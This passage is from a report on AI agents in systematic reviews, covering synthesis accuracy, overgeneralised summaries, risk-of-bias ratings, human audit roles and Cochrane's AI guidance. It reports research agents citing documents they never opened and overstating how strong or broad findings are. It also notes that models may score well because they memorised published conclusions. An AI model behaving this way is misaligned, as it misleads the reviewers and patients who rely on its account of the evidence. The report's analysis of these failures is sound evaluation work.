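Adding more trials of the same size would not correct the vote count. If the true effect is −0.15, each trial has only about a 32% chance of a significant result. About 13 of 40 such trials would be significant, so a majority vote would almost certainly indicate no effect, even though the pooled interval for those 40 trials would run from −0.181 to −0.119.

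Agents that work from written study summaries are especially likely to make this mistake, because a summary may reduce a trial's result to "no significant difference". Writing from an evidence table with pooled effects prevents it.

### When the mix of studies changes

A good summary should also change its conclusion when the evidence changes. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Cochrane reviews. Models read the trials in a review and wrote a conclusion. A program called RobotReviewer classified the conclusion as reporting a significant effect or not, and the researchers compared that classification with the review's own meta-analysis.

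GPT-4 matched the meta-analysis 64% of the time. About two thirds of the reviews had found no significant effect, so always answering "no effect" would have scored slightly higher. The measuring tool, RobotReviewer, was also weak. Its classifications of the summaries written by Cochrane's authors matched their meta-analyses only 69% of the time.

The team then removed some of the trials from 139 reviews with conflicting results, so that the pooled result should change from significant to non-significant or the reverse. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 53%. Part of the drop may be because these reviews were harder. DeYoung and colleagues also suggest that the models may have memorised the published conclusions during training, which would help only if the evidence stayed the same. If so, tests on published reviews overstate how well models would do on a new question.

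Shuffling the order of the trials also made some models switch between reporting an effect and reporting none, though GPT-4 switched less than most.

A parallel test on film reviews used a better measuring tool and gave a similar result. The sentiment of GPT-4's summaries correlated at 0.90 with the share of critics who liked the film. After the team removed some positive or negative reviews, the correlation with the mix of remaining reviews was 0.68.

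DeYoung and colleagues proposed generating several drafts and choosing one that agrees with the majority of the studies, or giving no answer if none does. For trials, they based the majority vote on statistical significance, so this method would pick a draft that reports no effect in the four-trial example. In their experiment, the chosen conclusions did lean towards no effect. Selecting the draft that agrees with a pooled estimate would avoid this problem.

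GPT-4 is long out of date, but developers can still use the test. They can take a review whose answer they know, remove a few trials or reverse their results, and check whether the agent's conclusion changes accordingly.

### Conclusions that are too broad

A conclusion can have the right direction and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

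- It described a whole category without a number, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It moved from the past tense, which describes the people studied, to the present.
- It recommended an action.

One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group, leaving out the dose, the comparison with placebo and the length of the trial.

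The next table gives the share of summaries that had a generalised conclusion. The summaries were of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20% of which had a generalised conclusion themselves. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
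| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

When Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accuracy, the odds of a generalised conclusion rose for every model they tried this on except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled across all the models. They don't know why. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero cut the odds by 76%.

They also compared three of the models with experts who write short summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*. For the same 100 medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the experts' summaries. None of the three was a Claude model, and Claude's summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals.

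These rates measure changes of wording, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. For example, a summary that changed "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to "does not" cause them counted as too broad. A systematic review of 40 trials may well justify the present tense. Leaving out the dose or the population is more serious, because readers may then apply the result to people it doesn't cover.

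*LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a synthesis still states which population was studied. Three small or older models summarised the abstracts behind 44 reviews, each about children, adults or older adults. The summaries kept the least information about age when the studies were about adults. One possible reason is that an age range such as 18 to 59 looks like the default and so not worth mentioning. But when a conclusion gives no age, a reader can't tell whether it covers everyone or only adults under 60.

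#### Later tests

No study seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison with current models, but related tests suggest a similar result. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, higher than either experts or laypeople did, and a model that readily accepts broad claims is less likely to narrow them.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the most informative later test, although it examined general research reports from seven systems, not systematic reviews. For each of a report's main conclusions, one model searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, with 3 or more meaning that it was materially stronger or broader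 than the evidence.

Between 23% and 93% of conclusions scored at least 3, depending on the system and the set of questions. Some conclusions combined separate findings into a claim that no source had tested. Others left out the conditions under which a result held, or presented an open problem as solved. The true shares may be lower, because a person who rated some of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

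GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. They relied on search results for the rest. The team therefore had both models write new reports, giving them the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or both.

| What the model received | Overstated conclusions, GPT-5.6 Luna | Overstated conclusions, Claude Sonnet 5 |
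|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Telling a model to be careful evidently helps much more when it can see the details that call for caution. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, the model tested judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion, which suggests that the discussion contains more of those details. An agent that summarizes studies from their abstracts may therefore overstate results even if it represents every abstract faithfully.

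Full texts and strict instructions are not always enough to make the conclusions match the evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM the full texts of 102 articles about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Their prompt forbade the tools to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. Two experts then rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one.

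The experts rated the syntheses as largely accurate, with average truthfulness scores between 3.6 and 4.3 out of 5. But all three tools overstated how far the literature agreed, and one described "absolute consensus". The team's request for a section on areas of agreement may have encouraged this. In a separate task, 84 articles mentioned the plume only in passing, but the tools classified between 40% and 79% of them as discussing it in substance. A synthesis based on those classifications would greatly overstate the amount of substantive evidence.

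One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of its source articles make the same mistake, so a summary can match its sources and still be wrong. This is why reviewers also judge the quality of each study.

### Agreement with published meta-analyses

When code calculates the effects, a developer can compare the results directly with published ones. In *LUMEN*, Huang and Lin (2026) did this for five medical questions that already had published meta-analyses. Their pipeline, also called LUMEN, extracts each study's numbers three times, uses another model to resolve differences, and runs a random-effects meta-analysis in standard statistical software.

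Huang and Lin could compare LUMEN's pooled result with the published one for 13 outcomes, and the direction of the effect was the same for all of them. The closest match was for SGLT2 inhibitors, a type of diabetes drug, in heart failure, where the trials were large and had similar designs. LUMEN's hazard ratio for the main outcome was 0.777 and the published one was 0.77. (A hazard ratio is similar to a risk ratio but accounts for when events happen.)

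Thirteen matches are weaker evidence than they seem. A system that gets the direction right 80% of the time would still match on 13 independent outcomes about 5% of the time. A matching direction also means little when the result is very uncertain. Two of the 13 matches came from reviews in which every interval LUMEN calculated was compatible with no effect, one on antidepressants in elderly people and the other on therapy for insomnia with depression. For remission of depression in the insomnia review, the odds ratio was 3.75 with an interval from 0.24 to 58.84, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

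LUMEN produced 34 pooled analyses, so 21 had no published result to match. Its results include a hazard ratio of 1.98 for scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire. Hazard ratios compare how quickly events happen, and a score isn't an event, so this looks like the wrong measure.

Some of the remaining differences were matters of judgement. In the insomnia review, the published meta-analysis converted sleep scores into a yes-or-no measure of improvement to make the trials more comparable. LUMEN pooled the data without converting them, and the results of its trials varied more.

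The extraction method also affected the conclusions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the data in a single pass, the odds ratio for bile-duct and related complications after keyhole removal of the gallbladder, compared with open surgery, was 0.88. LUMEN's full method gave 2.15, or about twice the odds of a complication, which matched the published direction. A report based on the single pass would have wrongly presented keyhole surgery as slightly safer on this outcome.

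*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports on a two-year research programme that compared AI output with what people had produced for completed reviews, using blinded evaluations. The AI systems wrote nine narratives describing tables of results, for six reviews. Scores ranged from 0 to 22, where 14 or less means high quality, so at least one narrative was not high quality. Raters considered all but one good or medium.

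The narrative for the largest table, with 100 studies, had 0.2 errors per study, or about 20 in all. Their effect on the conclusion depends on the type of error, since a single reversed effect might change it more than twenty wrong trial sizes would. Nine narratives are also few compared with the 51,352 data points the programme extracted.

Extraction in the programme had a median accuracy of 100% and a median completeness of 92%. It was less complete for studies with non-significant findings, and these omissions can bias a conclusion. Suppose a fifth trial joins the four in the earlier example and finds no effect, with the same standard error of 0.10. The pooled log risk ratio should then be −0.12. If the agent fails to extract the fifth trial, the result stays at −0.15, which overstates the effect by a quarter even though every number in the table is correct.

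### How models and experts judge risk of bias

A pooled result is only as trustworthy as the trials it combines. Cochrane's current tool for assessing bias in randomised trials is RoB 2, which covers five sources: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting of results. Reviewers answer questions about each source and rate it as low risk, some concerns or high risk.

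The overall rating mostly follows a rule. A trial is at low risk only if all five ratings are low, and at high risk if any one is high. Several "some concerns" ratings can also add up to high risk, but deciding when they do takes judgement. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) prompts a model to derive the overall rating from the five ratings. Code could apply the rule more reliably and leave only the unclear combinations to a person.

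The five ratings themselves are harder. In the antidepressant trials, more patients left early on placebo than on the drug. Whether this biased the results depends on why they left, and papers often don't explain that fully.

Models assess risk of bias more accurately when the questions are simple. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026) cites accuracy above 85% in an earlier test with a modified version of Cochrane's older tool, which relies more on explicit statements in the text. In another test, with the newer RoB 2, accuracy was as low as 57% for some sources of bias.

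Experts often disagree about these ratings. In 2020, Minozzi and colleagues reported a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.16 for the overall RoB 2 rating among experienced reviewers. The disagreement may come largely from differences in strictness. In *ROBoto2* (2025), two reviewers rated 20 trials independently, and one chose "some concerns" or "high risk" more often when a paper was unclear. After meeting to go through the official guidance, they agreed on every question, though this doesn't show that their ratings were correct.

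#### The trouble with Cochrane's ratings as a standard

*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 100 trials by Claude 2, an old model, with Cochrane's ratings and found a kappa of 0.22. Critics have objected that this number is hard to interpret because the Cochrane ratings are unreliable. An earlier comparison by Armijo-Olivo and colleagues found a kappa of 0.02 between Cochrane's ratings and those of outside reviewers, which is hardly better than chance. Critics also point out that Cochrane's reviewers may have consulted sources that the model never received.

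An unreliable standard limits the score any model can achieve. If each trial is either at low risk of bias or not, and Cochrane's rating is right 80% of the time, a perfect model would match Cochrane on only 80% of trials. A model that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of Cochrane's, would match on 68%.

A better standard is a fresh consensus among several reviewers. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers independently rated trials from Cochrane reviews and then resolved their differences. Averaged across the sources of bias, the models' accuracy was 65% against Cochrane's ratings and 74% against the new consensus. Some of the gain may come from the prompts, which the team developed on six of the trials its own reviewers had rated.

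Comparing a model with pairs of people gives a fairer idea of what is achievable. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model agreed with human ratings of overall risk more often than some human pairs in other studies agreed with each other, but less often than the best pairs, at about 80%. This doesn't make the model interchangeable with a reviewer, because a model that is consistently too lenient can agree with experts as often as they agree with one another and still push every conclusion in the same direction.

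### Certainty of the evidence

Reviewers assess risk of bias for each study, and they use GRADE to rate the certainty of all the evidence on an outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, results that disagree, imprecise estimates, studies that don't quite match the question, or signs that some studies were never published. Evidence from observational studies usually starts at low, and reviewers can raise the rating, for instance if the effect is very large.

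Code can supply part of this, such as the width of the interval and a measure of how much the trials differ, but the rest requires judgement. The pooled risk ratio in the four-trial example could be as low as 0.78 or as high as 0.95. One expert might lower the rating because a 5% reduction in risk may be too small to matter to patients, while another might leave it unchanged because the whole interval shows a benefit.

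Earlier errors also affect the certainty rating. If an agent has missed the trials that found no effect, the evidence will look more consistent than it is, and the agent will have no reason to lower the rating.

LUMEN assigns GRADE ratings automatically, but Huang and Lin didn't compare them with experts' ratings, and such comparisons seem scarce. Until there are more, an automatic rating of "high certainty" is better treated as a draft for a reviewer to check.

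### The right conclusion from half the evidence

An agent can reach the right conclusion without finding most of the studies. If it found a random half of the 40 antidepressant trials, the pooled odds ratio would probably stay near 0.38, and its interval would widen from 0.33–0.43 to about 0.32–0.46. The sentence about relapse would hardly change. LUMEN could not obtain 9 of the 15 studies in a published gallbladder review, mainly because they were too old to be available as PDFs, but its own review matched the direction of all four comparable outcomes.

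The missing studies matter more for other parts of the review. If only two of the 40 trials measured a rare side effect, an agent that finds half of the trials has about a one in four chance of missing both. The report would then omit the side effect, or might wrongly state that no trial had measured it. The same can happen with results for a particular age group. If the missing trials aren't a random sample, even the main estimate can be wrong, as in the example with the fifth trial.

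An agent can also find every study and still reach the wrong conclusion, as it would in the earlier example if it found all four trials and then drew its conclusion by counting significant results. A test therefore has to score the conclusion and the list of studies separately. MetaSyn does this, and the systems it tested scored only 51% to 62% on the direction of their conclusions.

Fluent writing is weak evidence that a report covers the relevant trials or that its conclusions match them. A model can write as fluently from 20 trials as from 40, and it can sound confident whether or not the evidence is strong. One of the weather experts described a Codex answer as plausible-sounding discussion that "kind of circles around a whole lot of nothing".

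Longer reports and more citations don't guarantee that the conclusions match the evidence. In the tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports and cited far more documents than the two GPT models, but it overstated 85% to 93% of its conclusions. In the weather study, Claude Code cited 79 of the 102 articles and Codex cited 27, but only one of the two experts clearly preferred the Claude synthesis. The other rated all three tools about equally.

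## Where do people check the work, and what do review organisations require?

A person who opens the right file or paper can find most of the errors described so far. But checking everything would use up the time that automation saves, so a team has to choose what to check.

### Five places to check

The next table compares five roles a person can take. The times are rough estimates for the antidepressant review, which has 13,595 records and 40 trials, assuming 0.9 minutes per abstract and 53 minutes per extraction.

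| Role | Can catch | Can't catch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second screener | Eligible studies that the model rejected | Studies that both reject | 204 hours for all abstracts |
| Judge of borderline records | Mistakes the model was unsure about | Confident wrong rejections | 38 hours if 19% are borderline |
| Checker of extracted values | Numbers from the wrong arm, time point or patient group | Studies lost in screening | Up to 35 hours |
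| Auditor of a random sample | A mistake that affects many records | A few missed studies among thousands | 4.5 hours for 300 abstracts |
| Approver of the outline | Missing outcomes and overlapping sections | Missing studies and wrong numbers | Probably under an hour |

A second screener protects best against missed studies but takes the most work. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by Cochrane and three other review organisations, cites an estimated 13% risk that a person screening abstracts alone will reject a relevant study. It suggests using a model as the second screener in rapid reviews, which often have only one. If the model independently missed 10% of eligible studies and the team kept every record that either the person or the model kept, the loss would fall to 1.3%, or somewhat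 more in practice because some abstracts mislead both. The person should decide before seeing the model's verdict, or they may follow it.

The 19% in the table comes from PARIS's review of chatbots, where 72 of 388 records were borderline. This check depends on the model identifying doubtful cases and a person reviewing them, but in that run the researcher told the agent to decide.

Checking an extracted value is quick if the system has stored the page and a quotation, so the 35 hours for a complete second extraction is an upper limit. Checking an empty field takes longer because the checker has to search the whole paper to confirm that the result isn't there. Checking only the fields on which two models disagree saves time but misses cases where both models make the same error.

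Approving the inclusion criteria before screening is more useful than approving the outline, because a wrong criterion affects every record. Checking the outline takes little effort, but by then it is too late to change which studies the review includes.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose a model rejects 10,000 records, and a person reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no eligible study. If a share p of the rejected records were eligible, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the share wrongly rejected is about 1%, or 100 missed studies. For a sample of n records with no errors, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ n.

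If the review had found 40 eligible studies, its sensitivity could therefore be as low as 40 ÷ 140, or 29%. The next table shows how many more rejected records the person would have to read, and again find none eligible, to rule out a large loss of eligible studies.

| Rejected records read | Time for abstracts | Missed studies still possible | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.5 hours | about 100 | 29% |
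| 1,000 | 15 hours | 28 | 59% |
| 2,400 | 36 hours | 10 | 80% |
| 6,400 | 96 hours | 2 | 95% |

To show that the model had found at least 95% of the eligible studies, someone would have to read nearly two thirds of the studies it rejected. A small sample can still detect a gross failure. If the model had misread a criterion and rejected 200 eligible studies, a sample of 300 rejected studies would almost certainly include at least one of them. Even one eligible study in the sample suggests that the model missed about 33 in total, which is a good reason to revise the prompt and screen everything again.

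These figures assume that the auditor recognises every eligible study. An auditor who reads only abstracts will often reject the same vague ones that the model rejected. Reading 300 full texts would avoid this problem but take about 35 hours.

### GPT-5 as a third reviewer

A model can also check people's screening decisions. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026), two people and GPT-5 independently screened the full texts for three orthopaedic reviews. A senior reviewer settled every disagreement, including those where the two people agreed but GPT-5 did not.

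| | Shoulder surgery | Elbow fractures in children | Ankle replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full texts | 35 | 70 | 146 |
| Eligible studies | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Eligible studies GPT-5 missed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ineligible studies GPT-5 included | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Papers on which the two people disagreed | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Time for GPT-5 | 18 minutes | 33 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Cost of GPT-5 | $0.84 | $1.58 | $3.29 |

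GPT-5 matched the senior reviewer's decision on all seven papers on which the two human reviewers disagreed. Its decision differed from both reviewers' on seven other papers, and the senior reviewer agreed with GPT-5 on four of them. In those four, both reviewers had included three ineligible studies, one with patients aged 19 when the limit was under 18, and had rejected an eligible study of ankle replacement. At about 7 minutes per paper, the senior reviewer would need less than an hour to check these seven papers, which is little time for correcting four errors.

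The human reviewers were right about the other three papers. GPT-5 had rejected two eligible studies because it could not find some required information. In one case, Vivekanantha and colleagues suspect that converting the PDF to text had removed that information. A team that let GPT-5 overrule its reviewers would have excluded both studies.

The study probably overstates GPT-5's accuracy. When GPT-5 and both people agreed, nobody checked the decision, so any error they shared counted as correct. The test also left out any eligible study that GPT-5 had rejected when it screened the abstracts. The last two reviews had only 15 eligible studies each, so the 93% sensitivity in each has a 95% confidence interval from 68% to nearly 100%.

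### The joint position and RAISE

The joint statement from November 2025 covers authors who publish with Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI or the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. These authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's methods or integrity. They remain responsible for the whole review, and a person has to oversee the AI.

Authors must disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements, for example about eligibility, extracted data, risk of bias or the strength of the evidence. They generally needn't mention AI help with spelling or grammar. The disclosure should include the tool's name and version, the date of use, its purpose, the evidence that it suits the review, its limitations, and any interest the authors have in it. Authors should also publish prompts and outputs where practical, and set out their planned use of AI in the protocol.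 According to Cochrane (2026), all its reviews now have a subheading for this disclosure.

The statement sets no minimum accuracy. For practical advice, it refers authors to RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three guidance papers on good practice, on building and testing tools, and on choosing and using them. The current version, the fourth, came out in March 2026. RAISE sorts uses of AI into five categories, three of which cover most of the work in a review:

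| Category | What a team may do with the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use it directly, allowing for known limitations | Exploring the literature with a search agent |
| Human verification | Use it after a person has checked it, usually by reading all of it | Drafting text |
| Validation within the review | Use it if a test on the review's own material shows adequate performance | Screening, extraction, quality assessment |

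The other two categories cover output that is only a starting point or supplement, and output that nobody should rely on. According to the excerpt published by Cochrane, search agents are acceptable for exploring a subject but not for formal evidence retrieval. This would rule out using a deep-research loop as a systematic review's main search.

Before using a tool, a team should ask what it is for, where its training and test data came from, how well it performs, whether the team can use it properly, and what its licence allows. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) lists possible reasons to reject a tool, including performance claims that come only from its developers. This reason would currently apply to both PARIS and ReviewPilot. Flemyng gives the current recommendation for all tools based on language models as "proceed with mitigations",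 meaning the team must verify the output or validate the tool within its own review.

A team can't easily validate a model within a single review when few studies are eligible. Suppose people screen a set of records and the model then finds every eligible study in it. With 15 eligible studies, the team could be 95% confident only that the model's sensitivity is above 82%. With 40, the figure is 93%, and showing a sensitivity above 95% would take 59 eligible studies with none missed. Many reviews don't have that many, so a team usually has to combine its own test with evidence from similar reviews.

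### PRISMA-LLM

Under PRISMA 2020, reviewers report the automation tools they used, but readers need more detail to trace an agent's mistake. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) proposes a reporting framework with three layers. The first is a checklist for every review that uses a language model, and it covers the system, its task, its inputs and outputs, human oversight, evaluation and failures.

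The second layer has five levels of technical detail. For an off-the-shelf product, authors report little more than the version, settings and validation status. Authors who write their own prompts also report the prompts and the model. At the highest level, for systems with several agents such as PARIS, they add each agent's role, how agents hand over work and resolve conflicts, and the logs. In PARIS's review of AI methods, such logs would have helped a reader see why four files had different counts of included papers.

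The levels are based on a system's complexity, which is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A single prompt that rejects records without a human check can damage a review more than a group of agents that only polishes the text. Under the third layer, evaluation should therefore be stronger when the output can change the evidence or conclusions, when people check little of it, or when errors are hard to reverse.

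Zabaleta and Lin based the PRISMA-LLM framework on 888 papers about automating reviews. Among papers since 2023 that used a software product, 38% reported no evaluation, compared with 9% of those that used a language model directly. Of 118 language-model papers with only positive overall assessments, 52% still said the system fell short of the reliability or performance it needed. PRISMA-LLM is one of several competing proposals. It reflects what developers have tended to report, and nobody has yet tested whether the extra detail helps readers find errors.

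### CESAR

Cochrane is running its own test of AI tools, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods (CESAR). *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an adaptive platform study, a design from clinical trials that compare several treatments with one shared control group and add or drop treatments along the way. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools and the control is the usual work of two trained people. Researchers can replace a tool that performs badly without restarting the study, which matters because a fixed test of a language model may be out of date before it is published.

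Cochrane's AI study uses updates of 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews to compare conventional, semi-automated and fully automated abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. Researchers measure accuracy, time and ease of use, and run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results change. They also trace how errors affect the meta-analyses and certainty ratings. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, lead researcher Gartlehner describes it as the first study that aims to measure how AI errors affect a review's conclusions.

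Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and kept five others in reserve. Its choice is not an endorsement. Gartlehner discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that RTI International, one of his employers, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal ties to either tool.

Researchers will drop a tool if its estimated sensitivity is below 80% for screening or 92% for extraction, or if more than 3% of its extracted data contain major errors, meaning errors that could lead to a wrong conclusion. They will also drop it if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is below 95% for screening or 97% for extraction.

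Under these rules, a tool that finds 36 of 40 eligible studies stays in the study because its interval runs from about 76% to 97%. A tool that finds 360 of 400 has the same 90% sensitivity but is removed because its interval ends at about 93%. Staying in the study is therefore not evidence that a tool finds 95% of eligible studies.

The screening thresholds come partly from a survey of 92 people reported in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025). The thresholds reflect what people expect of a review rather than the harm that missed studies cause. CESAR's data on how errors affect conclusions could provide a better basis.

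CESAR has not published results yet. In September 2026, Cochrane expected findings later that year. Even good results would leave the search, the synthesis and the written report untested.

### What surveys of the research find

Two surveys of published tests explain why Cochrane wants its own evidence. Lai and colleagues examined 229 studies, which together tested language models on 440 review tasks. For 99.8% of the tasks, the study didn't report locking the test set before improving the prompt, which means setting the test records aside so that nobody can adjust the prompt to fit them. Some teams may have done this without reporting it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.30 for reporting details of the model and 0.12 for information about a study protocol.

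They still claimed the model was ready for practical use in 47.5% of the tasks, nearly always with qualifications. A model tuned on the same records used to test it may do worse in a new review, so these claims need support from new data.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, by Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, reviewed 222 articles published between January 2021 and early 2025. About 62% covered abstract screening and 26% extraction. Only nine reported time or workload, although saving time is the main reason to automate. Only one was a randomised trial, and few tested a tool in a real review. None compared language models with older machine-learning tools, which need far less computing power and may be good enough for some screening. The search ended before most of the agents described here existed, so newer work may have filled some of these gaps.

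Many reviewers have used automation tools without waiting for better evidence. In a 2022 survey cited by Tahmasebi and colleagues, 89% of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines had used one. The main barrier to use was not knowing enough about how well the tools worked.

### Full automation or human responsibility?

The best argument for full automation is that human reviews also contain many errors and may be out of date by the time they are published. Many questions never get a review. If a model is more accurate than the person checking it, that person can make the result worse by overruling it. In the otto-SR test, the system found more of the eligible studies than the graduate-level researchers did, so letting those researchers veto its inclusions could have removed some eligible studies.

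The best argument for human responsibility is that reviews made with the same model can repeat the same errors. Separate teams tend to make different mistakes, so a second review of the same question can expose those in the first. If hundreds of teams use one model that tends to reject trials with a certain kind of abstract, all their reviews will lack the same evidence and will appear to confirm one another. If a review leads doctors to the wrong treatment, somebody also has to investigate, correct it and answer for the mistake, and a model can't be accountable even if it helps find the mistake.

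These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people can be responsible for a review without making every decision in it. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, call AI "a companion, not a replacement", but their example is a living review in which a tool could decide on abstracts by itself. The tool would have to perform well enough, flag disagreements and leave every decision open to audit.

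People still disagree about how much evidence a team needs before it stops checking individual decisions. For a review that will shape a clinical guideline, the published tests are too weak to justify stopping, since few show that the developers kept their test data separate from the data used for development. When the realistic alternative is an outdated review or none, an unchecked automated review could be useful, provided readers know that nobody has checked it.
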